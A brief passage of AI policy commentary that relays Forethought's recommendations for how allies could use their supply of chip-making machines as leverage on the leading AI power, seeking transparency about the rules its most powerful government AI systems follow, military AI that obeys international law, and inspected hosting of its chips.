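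Allies can still ask for things the leader can provide now. Forethought recommends pressing constantly for transparency about the rules that the US government's most powerful AI systems follow, and for military AI that obeys international law. They could also make each year's shipment of chip-making machines conditional on hosting a larger share of the leader's chips, with inspectors already in place to learn how its data centres work. If the leader refuses even this while it still needs the machines, the allies would be wise to sell them only for cash.
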